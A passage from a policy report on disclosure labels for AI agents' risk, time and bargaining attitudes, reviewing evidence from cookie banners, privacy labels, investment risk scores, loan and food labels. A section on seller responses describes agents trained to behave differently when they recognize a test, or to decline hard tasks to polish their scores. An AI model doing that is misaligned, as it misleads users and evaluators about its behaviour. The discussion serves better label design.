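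The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, dropped the planned browser setting from the negotiating position it adopted on October 21, 2026. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the Council would allow more cookies without consent, including those that a site needs for security or for its own anonymous visitor statistics. Sites would have to let users refuse other cookies with one click, then wait at least four months before asking again. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that countries such as Germany and France opposed the browser setting because they feared it would harm European businesses. Dachwitz (2026), in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*, describes intensive lobbying against it.

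None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and will then negotiate with the Council. Under the Council's text, member states would have a further 24 months to change their national laws. In noyb's *Open Letter*, a coalition of 19 organizations, businesses and academics urges the EU to get rid of the banners altogether.

Designers of a behavioural label could borrow the idea of asking less often. An agent might show its risk line before it invests 20,000 euros but not before it buys printer paper, and show it again only after an update changes the figure. That would keep Nadia's attention for the decisions with the most at stake.

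### What people understand of privacy labels

People who do look at a notice may still misunderstand it. Utz and colleagues asked survey respondents what would happen if they clicked "Decline" on a cookie banner. Of the 94 who answered, 28 expected to lose access to the website and 12 expected the site to behave exactly as if they had accepted.

The best case for a standardized format comes from Patrick Kelley, Lorrie Cranor and colleagues, who designed a privacy label modelled on the nutrition panel on American food. It replaces the text of a privacy policy with a grid that has a row for each kind of data and a column for each way of using or sharing it. In *Standardizing Privacy Notices* (2010), they asked 764 people to answer questions about companies' practices using either a standardized format or an ordinary policy. Those given a standardized format found answers faster and more accurately,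 and enjoyed the reading more. *Matcha* (2024) also cites earlier research as showing that standardized labels improve comprehension.

Labels have done less well in the app stores, where Apple introduced them in 2020 and Google in 2022. *Matcha* cites interviews with 24 ordinary users that found problems with how usable, understandable and effective Apple's labels were. Apple's labels have four levels, and the second alone contains 14 categories of data, according to *The Overview of Privacy Labels and their Compatibility with Privacy Policies* (2023). *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (2023) found that Android and iPhone users struggled to understand the labels, and that many missed important details because they didn't open the collapsed sections. *We Need a Standard* (2025) adds that Apple's labels can be hard to find and are sometimes misleading.

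The strongest evidence against relying on simpler notices comes from *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (2016), by Omri Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton. They showed people different versions of a privacy notice before asking them intimate questions. Some versions followed the usual advice on clear writing and layout, and others put the main points in a warning box. Simplification had little or no effect on how well people understood the notice or what rights they expected to have.

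The two experiments are compatible because they put people in different situations. Kelley and colleagues asked participants to find the answer to a question in a document. Ben-Shahar and Chilton's participants came across a notice on their way to a survey, as Nadia would come across a label while getting her savings invested. A good format helps someone who is already looking for an answer. The label would probably work better if the agent first asked Nadia for her own answer to the gamble and then showed its figure beside hers, because she would have a reason to look at it.

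Using shorter words won't be enough to make people understand disclosures either. *Senseful Consense* (Bećirović, Dao and colleagues, 2026) rewrote the standard descriptions of 11 purposes that appear in cookie banners. One readability formula put the original text on advertising profiles at a third-year college level and the new version at a seventh-grade level. But such formulas rely on features such as sentence length and word difficulty, and don't test whether anyone understands the text. The paper also notes that plain language cannot supply information that a banner leaves out. The sample label's phrase "an even chance of 100 or nothing for a sure 40 or more" contains no hard words, yet many readers would need to stop and think about it.

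### Europe's 1 to 7 risk score for investments

The existing label closest to one for risk attitude is the summary risk indicator, a score from 1 to 7 on the short document that European investors receive before they buy a fund or similar product. The score describes the product rather than whoever chose it, but an investor uses it as she would use a risk-attitude label, by comparing it with the risk she is willing to take.

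For a typical fund, the provider starts with past price changes and estimates a loss so large that only one outcome in 40 would be worse. It then finds the yearly volatility that would produce such a loss if returns followed a bell curve:

v = (√(3.842 − 2L) − 1.96) / √T

Here v is the volatility, T is the number of years the investor should hold the product, and L is the estimated loss, written as a negative logarithm. Over one year, a one-in-40 loss of about 18% gives a v of 10%, and a loss of about 34% gives 20%. The provider looks up v in a table of bands and then raises the score if there is a serious chance that the company behind the product will fail to pay.

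The EU introduced this score in 2018 for products such as investment-linked insurance, and extended it to ordinary funds in January 2023. Until then, those funds used another scale from 1 to 7, with different bands.

| Score | Volatility, old fund scale | Volatility, current scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.5% | under 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.5% to 2% | 0.5% to 5% |
| 3 | 2% to 5% | 5% to 12% |
| 4 | 5% to 10% | 12% to 20% |
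| 5 | 10% to 15% | 20% to 30% |
| 6 | 15% to 25% | 30% to 80% |
| 7 | 25% or more | 80% or more |

A fund with a volatility of 11% went from a risk rating of 5 to a 3 without changing any of its investments. An investor who had learned that she was comfortable with a 3 would now accept far more risk than before.

The scale may also lead readers to treat a 6 as twice as risky as a 3. Under the current bands, a fund that scores 6 may be from 2.5 to 16 times as volatile as one that scores 3. Readers may also take a 1 to mean no risk, and the documents for the old scale had to warn against this.

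A deeper problem is that most people don't mean volatility when they talk about risk. In *What Drives Risk Perception?* (2020), Holzmeister and colleagues asked nearly 7,000 people in nine countries, about a third of whom worked in finance, how risky several investments with the same expected return seemed. Volatility did not affect their answers, and the chance of losing money was the best predictor of them. Nadia's calmer portfolio has a risk score of 3 and her riskier one has a score of 5. But if returns follow a bell curve, the calmer portfolio loses money in about 31% of years and the riskier one in about 27%, because the riskier one has a much higher average return, which the score doesn't take into account. Nadia should worry about the size of the losses instead. The calmer portfolio loses more than a tenth of its value in about one year in 15, and the riskier one in about one year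 in seven.

Britain is moving away from the European design. In 2022 its regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, decided that venture capital trusts, which invest in small, young companies, must score at least 6 because the formula could understate their risk. It has since written new rules to replace the European documents, and in 2024 proposed a scale from 1 to 10. More steps would separate products more finely, but readers would still not know what each step means.

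### Wording the three lines

A behavioural label should therefore avoid a bare score. "Risk: 3 out of 7" would be quick to read, but Nadia couldn't tell whether she was a 3 herself. "A sure 40" is better because she can answer the same question herself, although some readers may take 40 as a score out of 100 or as the amount they will earn. An example from the task would probably be easiest to understand. The savings example below describes an agent that picks the riskier of Nadia's two portfolios, and the other two examples use the sample label's figures.

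| Task | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Savings | "Picks investments that lose more than a tenth in about one year in seven. Calmer ones do so in one year in 15 but earn less." |
| Airline points | "Keeps points worth 150 euros today if they will be worth at least 167 in a year." |
| Used car | "If you would pay 9,000 and the seller would take 8,000, settles at about 8,400 and refuses to pay more than 8,800." |

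A label can state time preference at least as plainly as risk, because the example needs two sums and a date but no probabilities. However, readers may treat the general version on the sample label as a question about interest rates. Giving up 100 in a year for 90 today is like borrowing at 11% interest. A reader whose savings account pays 3% might answer that she would want 97 today, which reflects her bank's rate more than her patience. The example in the table avoids this problem because airline points can't go into a savings account. Revealing present bias would take a second example with a longer delay, and few people would stop to compare the two.

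Fairness is the hardest to explain. The word sounds like praise, so Nadia might choose the agent with the "fairest" score without realizing that it gives away more of her money. "Bargaining" would be a more neutral heading. The line also has to cover both offers and refusals. Nadia can imagine a coin toss or a year's wait, but she never sees the gain her agent is dividing. She knows she would pay 9,000 euros for the car, but the seller's lowest price is a guess, so she can't tell from "keeps 60 out of 100" what she will pay.

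## Whether disclosures change what people choose

People can read and understand a label without changing what they choose. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from finance and food, where researchers have recorded what people borrowed, invested in or bought after seeing a disclosure. The most successful disclosures changed behaviour by about a tenth, and most had a much smaller effect or none.

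### Payday loans

An American payday loan is a small loan due on the borrower's next payday. The lender charges a fee of $15 to $17 for every $100 borrowed, and charges it again each time the borrower extends the loan. The fees usually amount to an annual interest rate of more than 400%.

In *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*, Bertrand and Morse (2010) tested whether clearer information would reduce payday borrowing. In 2008, 77 stores of a large lender handed out cash in envelopes that carried different information on different days. One envelope compared the fees on a $300 payday loan with the interest on the same credit card debt ($45 versus $2.50 for two weeks, and $270 versus $15 for three months). A second compared annual rates, such as 443% for a payday loan and 16% for a credit card, and a third showed how often people typically extend a loan before repaying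 it. A control group got the ordinary envelope. Bertrand and Morse used the lender's records to follow 1,441 borrowers for about four months.

Borrowers in the control group took out a loan in 54% of later pay periods and borrowed an average of $235 per pay period. The table of dollar fees lowered the share of pay periods with a loan by 5.9 percentage points, or 11%, and the average amount borrowed by $55. The annual rates and the repayment graphic lowered the average amount by $38 and $28, respectively, but their effects on how often people borrowed were less certain. The differences between the three envelopes were small enough to be due to chance.

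The dollar table probably worked by correcting borrowers' underestimates of what a loan costs. In a phone survey, about 40% of borrowers said they didn't know what it costs to borrow $300 for three months. Of those who gave a figure, most gave the fee for a single pay period, about $50, and only about 30% were in the right range. The survey reached 185 people, so these shares are rough. Half the borrowers also received a savings planner, a card listing small expenses they could cut to repay the loan. The planner had no effect, with or without the cost information.

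Only 21% of customers agreed to take part, and some participants may have borrowed from other lenders instead. Bertrand and Morse found an equally large effect at five stores with no competitor in the same postal area, but those stores had only 66 participants. Credit Slips' *Disclosure 2.5* (2013) adds that the experiment held the lender's behaviour fixed.

Borrowing less is not always better, either. A borrower who needs her car to get to work may be right to pay $45 for a loan that lets her repair it this week. The experiment shows that information can change behaviour, but a behavioural label should also lead people to keep only the choices they are better off keeping.

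### Credit cards and mutual funds

Many Mexican credit card customers also didn't know what their debts cost, but telling them had almost no effect. *Are Information Disclosures Effective?* (Seira, Elizondo and Laguna-Müggenburg, 2017) studied 167,190 of a large bank's riskier accounts. The average interest rate was 44% a year, and only 3% of surveyed customers claimed to know their exact rate. The average customer could have saved about 1,800 pesos a year, a fifth of a month's income, by moving the debt to the cheapest of the country's five largest banks.

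In February 2011 the bank sent 12,900 of these customers a letter showing their own interest rate in very large type. A month later their average debt was 35 pesos lower than the control group's, a difference of 0.2% that could easily be due to chance. Some customers might have borrowed more after the letter because they had feared a higher rate, cancelling out reductions by others. Seira and colleagues tested for this by comparing how much each customer's debt had changed, regardless of direction, and still found no effect.

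Another letter showed how many months it would take to clear the debt by making only minimum payments. Customers guessed 13 months on average, but the true average was 27. The letter corrected this mistake but did not reduce debt. Among customers who regularly paid interest or owed a lot, late payments rose by about 7% two months later. Seira and colleagues suggest that some of them gave up when they saw how long they would be paying. A behavioural label could discourage people too. If Nadia learns that the agent is bolder than she is but doesn't feel able to choose a portfolio herself, she may leave her savings in a current account, which could be worse than either portfolio.

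The bank also sent some customers a drawing of a thermometer that compared their risk of default with that of similar customers. Late payments fell by about 8% among those who learned their risk was high, and rose by about 8% among those the bank congratulated on their low risk. The effects of all the letters disappeared within two months. The congratulations apparently made people less careful. A label showing that an agent closely matches Nadia might likewise lead her to check its work less.

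American card companies have had to print a repayment notice on monthly statements since February 2010. The notice gives the monthly payment that would clear the balance in 36 months and compares the total cost with the cost of making only minimum payments. Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues (2015), in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, studied the notice's effect using data on 160 million accounts at the eight largest banks. They compared consumer cards with small business cards, which the law did not cover. The share of consumer accounts paying roughly the 36-month amount rose by 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3%, and overall payments did not detectably change.

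Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the notice saved customers at most $57 million a year in interest. Limits on fees in the same law saved them $11.9 billion, about 200 times as much. One reason for the small effect is that people who bank online rarely open the full statement. The 36-month figure was also poor advice for many who did see it. The median account was already on course to be paid off in 15 months, so a customer who took the figure as a recommendation could have ended up paying more slowly.

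Shortening a disclosure may save time without improving the decision. In *How Does Simplified Disclosure Affect Individuals' Mutual Fund Choices?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2011) had 186 Harvard staff members divide an imaginary $100,000 among four stock funds and another $100,000 among four bond funds. Participants later received a thousandth of the value of one of the two portfolios, about $100. Some received each fund's full prospectus and others a summary of two to four pages.

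The two groups chose funds with similar fees and past returns. Half the participants were investing for only one month, too short a time to earn back a large sales charge. They still chose funds with charges averaging 3%, two percentage points more than the cheapest funds on offer. Their funds would have had to beat the cheapest ones by about 2% in that month to make up the difference. The summary did not reduce this mistake, even though participants were well educated and had the document in front of them.

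The summary cut the average time spent on the decision from 31 minutes to 22.5, which is a benefit when people reach the same decision either way. A behavioural label would not save time in this way, because it would give people something extra to read rather than shorten an existing disclosure.

ASIC and AFM's *Disclosure* (2019), a joint report by the financial regulators of Australia and the Netherlands, is similarly sceptical. It draws on a decade of case studies from four countries and concludes that mandatory disclosures and warnings have often failed and have sometimes added to the harm. It also argues that simplifying a document does not make the underlying decision simple, which fits the Harvard result. Case studies can't show how often disclosure fails, since regulators may pick the striking ones, but they do show that well-intentioned, officially approved disclosures can fail.

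### Food labels

Food labels have a small but measurable effect. Cochrane's *Can calorie (energy) labelling change people's selection and consumption of food or alcohol?* (2025) reviews 25 studies, most of them in restaurants, cafeterias and supermarkets. In randomized studies of what 9,850 people selected, calorie labels reduced a typical 600-kilocalorie meal by 11 kilocalories, or 1.8%. The reviewers have high confidence in that figure. They also report a reduction of 35 kilocalories in what people ate, but with low confidence, because most of those studies were short and took place in laboratories. The review covers research up to August 2021, and an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre pointed out that it leaves out some recent studies.

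The largest test in shops took place in France in 2016, when the government was choosing among four labels for the front of food packages. Dubois, Albuquerque and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Effects of front-of-pack labels on the nutritional quality of supermarket food purchases*. They put 1.9 million labels on 1,266 products, testing each of the four labels in ten supermarkets for ten weeks, with 20 other supermarkets as a control group. They recorded almost 1.7 million purchases.

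The most effective label was Nutri-Score, which grades a food from A to E on a coloured scale. Purchases of foods in the healthiest third of their category rose by 14%, but purchases of less healthy foods did not fall, so the nutritional quality of the labelled foods people bought improved by only 2.5%. Purchases of unlabelled foods did not change, which suggests that shoppers do not avoid a product because it lacks a label. If users treated AI agents the same way, a company could leave the label off an agent that would score badly and lose few customers.

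Nutri-Score also worked better in categories whose products differed more in nutritional quality. A label may therefore do less to help people choose among the newest AI models, whose attitudes to risk have become more alike.

The four labels' effects in supermarkets were on average 17 times smaller than in comparable laboratory studies. Shoppers in a laboratory have fewer distractions and may guess what the researchers want to see. Dubois and colleagues cite a similar gap for calorie labels on menus, which reduced meals by 18 kilocalories in laboratory and online studies but by 8 in restaurants, where the effect was not statistically significant. If the supermarket ratio held for AI agents, a behavioural label that changed 34% of choices in an online experiment would change 2% in daily use. The ratio may well differ for agents, but any result from an experiment in which participants have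 little to do except read a label should be scaled down substantially.

### What separates the successes from the failures

Five conditions seem to account for much of the difference. Disclosures work best when they correct a mistaken belief, concern something readers already have a preference about, put the options on one scale, appear when people are choosing, and leave an easy alternative. The table shows how far each disclosure met these conditions. The effects are in different units, so their sizes aren't directly comparable.

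| Disclosure | Mistake corrected | Clear preference | One scale | Moment of choice | Easy alternative | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payday fees in dollars | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nearly | Partly | 11% fewer loans |
| Nutri-Score | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Purchases 2.5% healthier |
| Calorie labels | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.8% fewer calories selected |
| US repayment notice | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | 0.4 points more accounts pay the 36-month amount |
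| Mexican interest rate | Yes | Yes | No | No | For some | None overall |
| Short fund prospectus | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | None |

These verdicts cover only a few studies whose results were already known, so the pattern could partly be luck. Comparisons within a single study are better evidence, and several of the studies include one.

The Mexican letters suggest why an alternative matters. Among customers who also had an active card at another bank, the letter about interest rates cut average debt by 525 pesos, or 3%, in the first month. These customers could move their borrowing without applying for anything. This result is only suggestive, because Seira and colleagues examined several groups and people with several cards may differ in other ways. But it helps explain why the letter about repayment times failed, since a customer who learns that she will be in debt for 27 months needs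 spare money to shorten that time.

In a laboratory experiment by Crosetto and colleagues, which Dubois and colleagues describe, participants shopped from a catalogue of 290 products, then shopped again after the researchers had added one of five labels, including the four from the French supermarkets. Nutri-Score improved their baskets the most, and a label called SENS improved them the least. Both give a food a single rating, but Nutri-Score shows the whole range from A to E with the product's grade enlarged, while SENS shows only the symbol for the product's own category. The labels also differ in other ways, such as SENS's advice on how often to eat the food, but the comparison suggests that people use a rating more when they can see the whole scale.

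A disclosure can arrive too late for one decision and still affect the next. The payday envelope came with the cash, when borrowers could no longer reconsider that loan. The dollar table still reduced borrowing by about 3.5 percentage points in the following pay period and 6.4 in the one after that, possibly because people needed time to save enough to stop. The Mexican letters, by contrast, arrived when customers had no particular decision to make. Good timing isn't sufficient, though, because the Harvard staff had their summaries while they chose, and the summaries had little effect.

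Borrowers also didn't need to reflect on the payday table, since anyone would rather pay $15 than $270 for the same credit. People reading a food label may want fewer calories but also want the dessert. This conflict may be why food labels have such small effects even though they meet almost every other condition.

### Costs everyone wants to cut, and risks that must suit the person

Every disclosure in the table concerns something nearly everyone wants less of, such as fees, interest, calories or sugar, so all readers can follow the same rule of preferring the lower figure. Risk attitude is different because its best value depends on the person. An agent that takes a sure 40 over an even chance of 100 or nothing suits a principal who would do the same, but not one who would give up the gamble only for a sure 48 or more.

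This difference makes a behavioural label harder to use. If the label shows a fee of x, Nadia can see that her loss is x. But her loss from the agent's risk attitude depends on how far the agent's figure is from her own, and the label shows only the agent's, so she has to supply her own.

Suppose a user can choose between an agent that takes a sure 40 and one that takes a sure 48, and her true figure is 46. The second agent is the better match, but if she underestimates her figure by more than 2, it will fall below the midpoint of 44 and she will choose the first. If her estimates are normally distributed around her true figure with a standard deviation of 5, she will make that mistake about a third of the time, even though she has read both labels correctly. Someone whose true figure is 50 will make it only about 12% of the time. The label is therefore most reliable for people whose preferences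 are far from the midpoint, who also lose the most from choosing the wrong agent.

Readers may also assume that less risk is better, as they do with lower fees or less sugar. Suppose that half of 100 users are best matched by the agent at 40 and half by the agent at 48. If they choose at random, about 50 will get the right agent. If they all choose the more cautious agent, exactly 50 will, so the label will not have improved the match between users and agents. In Freer and colleagues' experiment, too, investors who could see experts' appetite for risk did not pick experts like themselves.

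A similar problem arises when people choose between delegating and deciding for themselves. Suppose 100 people are about to hand over their savings, and 30 of them would do better to keep the choice. A label with the same effect as the payday table would persuade 11 people to keep it. If all 11 are among the 30, the label has helped more than a third of the people who would have been wrong to delegate. If it alarms people at random, only about three of the 11 will be among the 30, and the other eight would have done better to delegate. The delegation rate falls by 11% in both cases, so a study that measured only that rate would show the same success.

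A label can also help people without changing the delegation rate. If it leads ten people to keep a choice and ten others to hand one over, the rate stays the same, although all 20 may be better off. The test that Seira and colleagues used for opposite reactions would detect these changes, but it wouldn't show whether each change suited the person who made it. To find that out, a trial of behavioural labels would have to measure each participant's preferences first, then compare them with the option she ends up with.

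A small average effect is also harder to count as a benefit for a risk label than for a calorie label. Cochrane's reviewers think that 11 fewer kilocalories per meal could matter for public health, because people eat every day and most would benefit from eating less. No single change in risk-taking is good for most people, so an average shift toward caution could help Nadia and harm her neighbour. Money Management, a trade publication, reports that the Australian and Dutch regulators found that a disclosure's effects differ from person to person. This variation is the main difficulty with a risk label and a lesser problem for a warning about fees.

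The agent could reduce the difficulty by showing Nadia how far its figure is from her answer, for example "8 more cautious than you". Everyone wants a smaller mismatch, so the familiar rule works again. Her answer may still be wrong, and a precise-looking difference could make her trust it too much.

The three dispositions pose this problem to different degrees. Time preference poses it too, but with airline points the choice is between two sums, and Nadia probably knows which she would take. Fairness tendency is more like a fee, because most people buying a used car want to pay less. A line on the label about bargaining might therefore change choices more easily than a line about risk. It would also steer most buyers toward the toughest agent, including some who would rather split the gain and some who would lose the car when the seller walked away.

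### How the behavioural label scores

The label does well on two of the five conditions and depends heavily on its design for the others.

| Condition | Score | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| A mistaken belief to correct | High | Showing the line only when the agent differs clearly from the user |
| A preference the reader already holds | Low for risk, medium for time, high for bargaining | Asking about the actual task, in euros |
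| One scale | Medium | Placing the user's own answer beside the agent's |
| The moment of choice | High | Showing the line on the screen where the user approves the task |
| An easy alternative | Low to high | Letting the user change the instruction on the same screen |

The main strength of a behavioural label is that it would correct a mistaken belief. People in He and colleagues' experiment expected an AI to choose much as they would, and they had little chance of discovering the error for themselves. Like the payday borrowers, they held a specific false belief that a short message could correct. The label is less useful when an agent does choose much as its user would. Results from the Mexican thermometer suggest that reassurance can do harm, so the agent might show nothing when the difference is small.

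An agent can also time the disclosure better than a bank or a supermarket can. The payday lender could print the disclosure only on the envelope, but an agent can pause before it invests and show one line about that decision. People may still dismiss the line, as they dismiss cookie banners, but it will appear while they can act on it.

The designer's most important decisions are about what alternative to offer. If Nadia's only other option is to spend an evening comparing portfolios, she may go ahead with an agent she knows to be too bold, and she may be right to. Switching to another agent could mean opening a new account and entering her card details again, and it won't help if the other agents choose the same portfolio. The easiest alternative is to keep the agent and change its instructions, for example with a button marked "choose the calmer portfolio". She would then be in the same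 position as the Mexican customers who already had a second card, and she would make the part of the decision she cares about herself.

Without such a button, a label would probably have an effect closer to that of calorie counts than to that of the payday table. Even the payday table prevented only about one in ten loans, though it concerned a cost that every borrower wanted to avoid. To use a line about risk, people also need to know their own preferences, so it could change what they choose more than it improves how well the choice suits them.

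## How sellers respond when disclosure is required

The lender in Bertrand and Morse's payday trial did not change its loans, but a company required to label its AI agent might retrain the agent, game the test or print a false figure. Its response could help even people who never read the label, or it could undo the label's benefit to readers.

### Why silence should signal the worst

In theory, good sellers will disclose even if no law requires it. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out a version of this argument, now known as unravelling. Suppose five companies sell bargaining agents that save the buyer an average of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 euros per purchase. Each company can prove its figure at no cost. Buyers know the five figures but not which agent has which, and they will pay whatever they expect to save.

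1. If every company stays silent, buyers expect the average, 30 euros. The companies with the 40 and 50 euro agents can charge more by publishing their figures.
2. The silent agents now save 20 euros on average, so the company with the 30 euro agent publishes too.
3. The last two average 15 euros, so the company with the 20 euro agent publishes.
4. Only the worst agent is left, and buyers know that it saves 10 euros even if its maker says nothing.

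A small publishing cost can stop the process early. If the cost is 6 euros per purchase, the company with the 20 euro agent does not publish at step 3, because publishing would earn it only 5 euros.

Unravelling also requires buyers to be suspicious of silence, and many aren't. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), one player, the sender, decided whether to reveal information to another, the receiver. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, and they predicted fairly accurately how receivers would respond. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they received repeated feedback. If buyers in the example kept expecting 30 euros from any silent company, unravelling would end at step 1, and buyers of the two worst agents would overpay by 10 and 20 euros.

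Nadia gets little feedback of this kind because she rarely learns what a different agent would have done. The French shoppers who kept buying unlabelled food didn't treat a missing label as bad news either. A VoxEU column concludes that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". A law could require an AI agent's label to show "not tested" wherever a figure is missing.

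### When buyers want different things

Unravelling assumes that all buyers rank the products in the same order. That is roughly true of bargaining but false of risk attitude.

Suppose a bank offers one investment agent. Customers don't know the smallest sure amount the agent would accept in place of an even chance of 100 or nothing, but they think 32, 40 and 48 are equally likely. The customers fall into three equal groups, whose own smallest amounts are also 32, 40 and 48. Each customer will delegate if she expects the gap between her amount and the agent's to be 10 or less. If the bank says nothing, customers at 32 and 48 expect an average gap of 8 and those at 40 expect about 5, so everyone delegates.

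If the bank discloses that its agent's figure is 48, the customers at 32 face a gap of 16 and leave, so the bank does better by not disclosing it. If the figure is 40, the bank can publish it without losing any customers. Shrewd customers may work out that a bank that doesn't disclose has an agent at 32 or 48, but they can't tell which. Each group therefore expects a gap of 8 on average, and everyone still delegates.

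Sellers can therefore keep leaving labels off even when customers correctly infer what a missing label means. The unlabelled agents would be the unusual ones, where a warning would most help customers they don't suit. This is a better argument for compulsory risk labels than any general claim that companies hide bad products.

### Chile's warning labels

Companies can respond to a compulsory label by improving what they sell. Chile introduced the first compulsory national system of food warnings in June 2016. Packaged foods had to carry a warning on the front for each limit they exceeded, including 22.5 grams of sugar and 350 kilocalories per 100 grams.

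Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023), in *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, followed the cereal purchases of 524,000 regular Walmart customers and compared the contents of 94 cereals before and after the law. They also asked 1,500 people in Argentina to guess how much sugar and how many calories each cereal contained, to learn what shoppers believe when there are no warnings.

Demand for labelled cereals that people had wrongly thought were low in sugar and calories fell by 40% relative to unlabelled cereals, and the drop lasted. Demand for cereals that people already thought were sugary fell only slightly and temporarily. Manufacturers changed many recipes to bring cereals just below a limit, cutting sugar content by 11.5% and calorie content by 2.8%.

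Barahona and colleagues built a model of the cereal market to separate the effect of shoppers' choices from the effect of recipe changes, allowing more parts of the market to respond at each step. They express the benefit to consumers as a single sum of money covering health, price and taste.

| What responds to the labels | Benefit per consumer per year |
|---|---|
| Shoppers' choices | $0.27 |
| Choices and prices | $0.25 |
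| Choices, prices and recipes | $0.46 |

The sums are small because the average customer spent only about $25 a year on cereal. But recipe changes account for nearly half of the total, and they affect even shoppers who never look at the front of the box. Those shoppers also pay for the changes, since the new recipes raised production costs by an estimated 4.4% of the average cereal price. Barahona and colleagues assume that the new recipes taste the same as the old ones, but report that their main findings hold when they change this assumption.

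Where the limit is set affects how much manufacturers improve their recipes. If only shoppers responded, the best limit for sugar in the model would be 16.5 grams, because it best helps shoppers see which cereals to avoid. Once manufacturers can change their recipes, the best limit is 8.5 grams, because it gives them a reason to cut more sugar. A follow-up, *Food Labeling Policies* by Barahona, Otero and Otero Ruiz-Tagle, covers other kinds of food and finds that the amount of recipe change varied widely, probably because some foods are cheaper to alter than others.

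Evidence from other countries supports this. *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* (Shangguan et al., 2019) pooled 60 studies from 11 countries. Labels reduced the calories people consumed by 6.6%, and they reduced the sodium and artificial trans fat in products by 8.9% and 64.3%. The sodium figure comes from only four studies, and its margin of error extends almost to zero. The trans fat figure comes from only three, but even the low end of its margin of error is a cut of more than a third.

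On a behavioural label, the closest equivalent to cutting sugar is narrowing the range, because nobody wants an agent whose attitude to risk depends on which option comes first. A company that had to print "a sure 33 to 49" would have a reason to make its agent more consistent. This might also be easy, judging by how quickly Buchanan and Foster's retraining removed most of one small model's position bias. Nadia would then get a more consistent agent even if she never read the label.

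A figure such as "a sure 40" may put less pressure on companies than a label with an intuitive message. Ganderats-Fuentes and Morgan (2023), in *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices*, reviewed 39 articles and found that manufacturers changed their recipes in response to labels with an intuitive message but not to bare numbers. Compulsory labels also had larger and more consistent effects than voluntary ones. Adding a warning symbol to the figure would put more pressure on companies, but it would push them to change every agent in the same direction, including agents that already suit their users.

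### False privacy labels

A company can also leave its product unchanged and describe it inaccurately. App developers fill in their own privacy labels, and researchers who check those labels against what the apps do find many errors. *Lalaine* (2022) reports 3,423 cases of non-compliance in a test of 5,102 iPhone apps. *PrivPRISM* (2026) cites research on nearly 5,000 Android apps, 81% of which misrepresented their data practices. It also cites a comparison of more than 100,000 apps available on both Apple's and Google's platforms, which found that 60% had different disclosures on each. Some of those differences may arise because Apple and Google ask developers different questions.

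Outsiders can check an app's disclosures without the developer's help. In *AVP-Inspect*, Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues (2026) tested apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset, which offers no interface for automated testing. They built a device that imitates a Bluetooth mouse and keyboard and used it to operate 324 apps for 20 minutes each. They then compared the data each app sent with its privacy policy, its label and a machine-readable declaration that developers submit to Apple. They found at least one violation in 188 of the apps (58%). Apple uses the machine-readable declaration in its review, so a developer who fills it in wrongly can mislead the reviewer as well.

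Many of these errors are probably honest. *Lalaine* and Xiong and colleagues both trace errors to third-party code in apps and to Apple's unclear guidance or categories. Similarly, a firm that builds a travel agent on another company's model might print a risk figure in good faith and never learn that a model update had changed the risk. This is another reason to test the finished agent instead of relying on a form the seller fills in.

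### Passing the test and nothing else

A company can also publish a true test result that misleads. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognized the official emissions test. The company's diesel cars met the American limit for nitrogen oxides on the test bench but emitted up to 40 times that limit on the road. Researchers had already exposed the gap by measuring exhaust during normal driving.

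Chen and colleagues foresee an AI version of this trick, but a company could get the same result without writing any special software. Suppose it trains its agent on thousands of coin-toss questions until the agent's figure rises from 38 to 46. The new figure may hold for other coin tosses, but the agent won't necessarily become bolder with savings. The boldness that Kocielnik and colleagues induced in one game barely carried over to another. The developers might mistake a change in the agent's answers to one kind of question for a change in its attitude to risk.

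Developers could also train an agent, deliberately or not, to act differently when it recognizes a test. Either way, Nadia would see 46 on the label and get an agent that invests like one labelled 38.

Sellers can also improve a score by choosing their customers. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, note that public report cards for health care led to "risk selection", in which providers favour patients who are less likely to worsen their results. An AI company could similarly make its agent decline awkward tasks. An agent that refuses every close decision might have a narrow, reassuring range on its label but would be no help with the decisions users find hardest. The label should therefore show how often the agent refused during the test.

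### Advisers who disclose their conflicts

Disclosure can also make the people who disclose behave worse. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) showed this with advisers who had a conflict of interest. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the experiment in detail. Some of the 147 students estimated the value of six jars of coins after seeing each one for about ten seconds. The others, acting as advisers, examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and suggested a value to an estimator.

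Estimators always earned more for accurate estimates. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, while others earned more when the estimator guessed high. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Advisers earned more for | Did estimators know? | Average advice | Advice minus adviser's own private estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | Yes | $16.48 | Less than $1 |
| High estimates | No | $20.16 | $3.32 |
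| High estimates | Yes | $24.16 | More than $7 |

Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may feel free to mislead someone who has been warned (moral licensing). They also suggest that advisers may inflate their advice to compensate for the discount they expect estimators to apply. Estimators did not discount the advice enough to protect themselves.

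The effect on advisers reappeared in a direct replication of a follow-up experiment about house prices. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used coin jars again to study advisers with a reputation to protect. They also warn that compulsory disclosure can make advice worse, and say it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

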